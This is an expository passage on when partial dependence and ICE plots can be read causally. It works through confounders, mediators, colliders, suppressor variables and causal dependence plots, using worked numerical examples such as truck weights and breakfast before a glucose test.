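An unmeasured common cause is the most familiar problem. Suppose that good schools raise house prices and that areas with good schools have larger houses. If the regressor has no input for school quality, the PD curve for floor area includes part of the schools' effect. No plot of f can show this, because f combines the two effects.

Including a mediator, an input on the causal path from the plotted input to the outcome, among the background inputs removes part of the total effect from the plot. In the raw Boston data, house prices rise with distance from the employment centres, but the ICE curves from a random forest fall, though the fall is substantial only very near the centres. Zhao and Hastie suggest that areas farther out are more expensive for indirect reasons, such as less crime, and that buyers would pay more for the closer of two otherwise identical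 areas.

Reading such a curve as a direct effect also requires assuming that nothing unmeasured links the mediator to the outcome. Shimokawa (2025), in *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation*, shows that this kind of bias can arise even when the plotted input shares no unmeasured cause with any other variable. Suppose each unit of x₁ raises an unrecorded variable m by one unit, and each unit of m raises both x₂ and the outcome by one unit. The effect of x₁ that bypasses x₂ is 1. If the random variation in m and in x₂ is equally large, a linear regression on x₁ and x₂ gives x₁ a slope of only 0.5, because x₂ also carries information about m, so holding x₂ fixed partly holds m fixed too.

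A background input that both the plotted input and the outcome affect can erase an effect completely. Suppose a regressor predicts a house's sale price from its floor area and from a later tax bill, which depends on both area and sale price. In suitable units,

price = area + e and tax = area + price + u,

where e and u are independent noise with equal variance. The best prediction of price is tax ÷ 2, so the PD curve for area is flat, although area raises the price one for one. Dropping the tax bill gives the correct slope but doubles the variance of the prediction error. Someone who chooses inputs only for accuracy will keep the tax bill and get the wrong causal curve.

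In a simulation by Molnar and colleagues, a linear model explained 94% of the variance, and its five inputs had coefficients between 0.32 and 0.34 in absolute value. Three of the five inputs do not cause the outcome, but a reader could not identify them from the model's accuracy or coefficients.

### Inputs that only cancel noise

An input can have a steep PD curve even if it is unrelated to the outcome. Suppose a weighbridge weighs loaded trucks, and a regressor predicts the weight of the cargo, y, from the loaded weight x₁ and the empty truck's weight x₂. Since x₁ = y + x₂, the perfect regressor is

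f = x₁ − x₂.

The PD curve for x₂, the truck's weight, has a slope of −1 because PD holds the loaded weight fixed, and a heavier truck with the same loaded weight must be carrying less cargo. But if the company assigns loads without regard to the truck, buying heavier trucks would not make the loads lighter.

Statisticians call an input like x₂ a suppressor. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive its PD curve for a more general case. The outcome y is −1 or 1, x₁ = y + η₁ and x₂ = η₂, where the noise terms η₁ and η₂ have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The best linear score for telling the two outcomes apart is

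f = αx₁ − αc(s₁/s₂)x₂, with α = 1/√(1 + (cs₁/s₂)²).

The PD curve for x₂ therefore has a slope of −αcs₁/s₂, which is zero only if the noise terms are uncorrelated. With c = 0.8, s₁² = 0.8 and s₂² = 0.5, the slopes are 0.70 for x₁ and −0.71 for x₂. The curve is slightly steeper for x₂, even though x₂ is unrelated to the outcome and its M plot is flat at any correlation.

The PD curve describes f correctly, because the score uses x₂. It misleads only a reader who takes its slope as evidence of a link between x₂ and the outcome. A flat M plot beside a sloping PD curve is a useful warning that an input may be a suppressor, but it isn't proof, since direct and indirect effects of equal size and opposite sign produce the same pattern. Wilming and colleagues studied only a linear case without interactions, and they don't expect real suppressors to be completely unrelated to the outcome.

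The problem also occurs with simpler regressors. In *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025) find that linear and additive models also assign importance to suppressors. Their remedy builds on a measure for linear models, the covariance of an input with the prediction divided by the variance of the prediction. In the truck example, this measure is 1 for the loaded weight and 0 for the empty truck's weight.

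Suppressors are hardest to recognise in unfamiliar subjects. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe patients who eat breakfast before a diabetes test, with blood glucose

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise,

where C is the carbohydrate they ate and Y is 1 for patients with diabetes. At a given glucose level, a larger breakfast lowers the predicted risk, because the food explains the high reading. Few people would conclude that a large breakfast prevents diabetes. If C were an obscure protein, however, a researcher might well take the same slope for a protective effect.

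Martin and Haufe warn that examining each input on its own isn't enough either, because some inputs matter only in combination, as in the earlier products whose separate curves were flat.

### Changing the downstream inputs as well

*Causal Dependence Plots*, by Joshua Loftus, Lucius Bynum and Sakina Hansen, replaces the fixed background values with an explicit causal model of the inputs. A plot of total effects takes three steps.

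1. Write down which inputs the plotted input affects, and by what equations.
2. For each row and each grid value, set the plotted input to that value and recalculate the inputs it affects, keeping the row's own random deviation from each equation.
3. Compute f for the altered rows and average the predictions at each grid value.

In the paper's main example, parental income P affects school funding F, and both affect graduates' starting salary S:

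F = 2P³ + noise and S = F − P² + noise,

where both noise terms have a standard deviation of 0.2. Take a row with P = 0.5 and F = 0.35. The equation gives funding of 0.25, so the row's deviation is 0.10. If P rises to 1, funding becomes 2 + 0.10 = 2.10. A regressor that has learned the salary equation exactly then raises its prediction from 0.10 to 1.10. The row's ICE curve keeps funding at 0.35, and its prediction falls from 0.10 to −0.65. That curve also relies on extrapolation, because funding of 0.35 is more than eight standard deviations below what the equation gives at P = 1.

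The paper proves that a PD plot with ICE curves shows the direct effect of an input on the prediction, for any regressor and any causal model of the inputs. The proof doesn't cover the input's effect on the actual outcome. For a random forest trained on the salary data, PD, ALE and SHAP plots all rise weakly with parental income, while the total-effect plot rises strongly. For a neural network trained on protein measurements from human cells, the predicted level of one protein falls as the protein PKA increases in the PD and ALE plots, but rises in the total-effect plot.

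The method also produces the correct curve for x₂ in the truck example, which is flat. In the causal model, a heavier truck increases the loaded weight by the same amount, so x₁ and x₂ rise together and f doesn't change.

In return, the user has to supply causal arrows and equations for the plotted input and everything it affects, though not for the causes of the outcome. A wrong equation produces a misleading plot that looks as convincing as a correct one. Data can't always reveal the arrows, even when the inputs look unrelated. In an example from Zhao, x₁ and x₂ are independent random signs, each equally likely to be −1 or 1, and f = x₂, so x₁ seems irrelevant. But if x₂ is the product of x₁ and a hidden random sign, flipping x₁ also flips x₂ and reverses every prediction.

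When users are unsure of the causal model, *Causal Dependence Plots* suggests plotting the range of curves that several candidate models produce. For the salary data, one candidate could leave out the arrow from income to funding, which makes the total effect equal to the direct effect. The range isn't a confidence band, and the true curve can lie outside it if every candidate is wrong. Even a correct model of the inputs doesn't remove the influence of an unmeasured variable that affects both the plotted input and the outcome, because f was fitted to data that already contained that influence.

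Zhao and Hastie therefore recommend using PD curves to suggest causal hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with a randomized experiment or a carefully designed observational study. If an experimenter assigns the plotted input at random, no arrow in the causal graph points into it, so there are no back-door paths. Background inputs recorded before the assignment then satisfy both parts of the back-door criterion.
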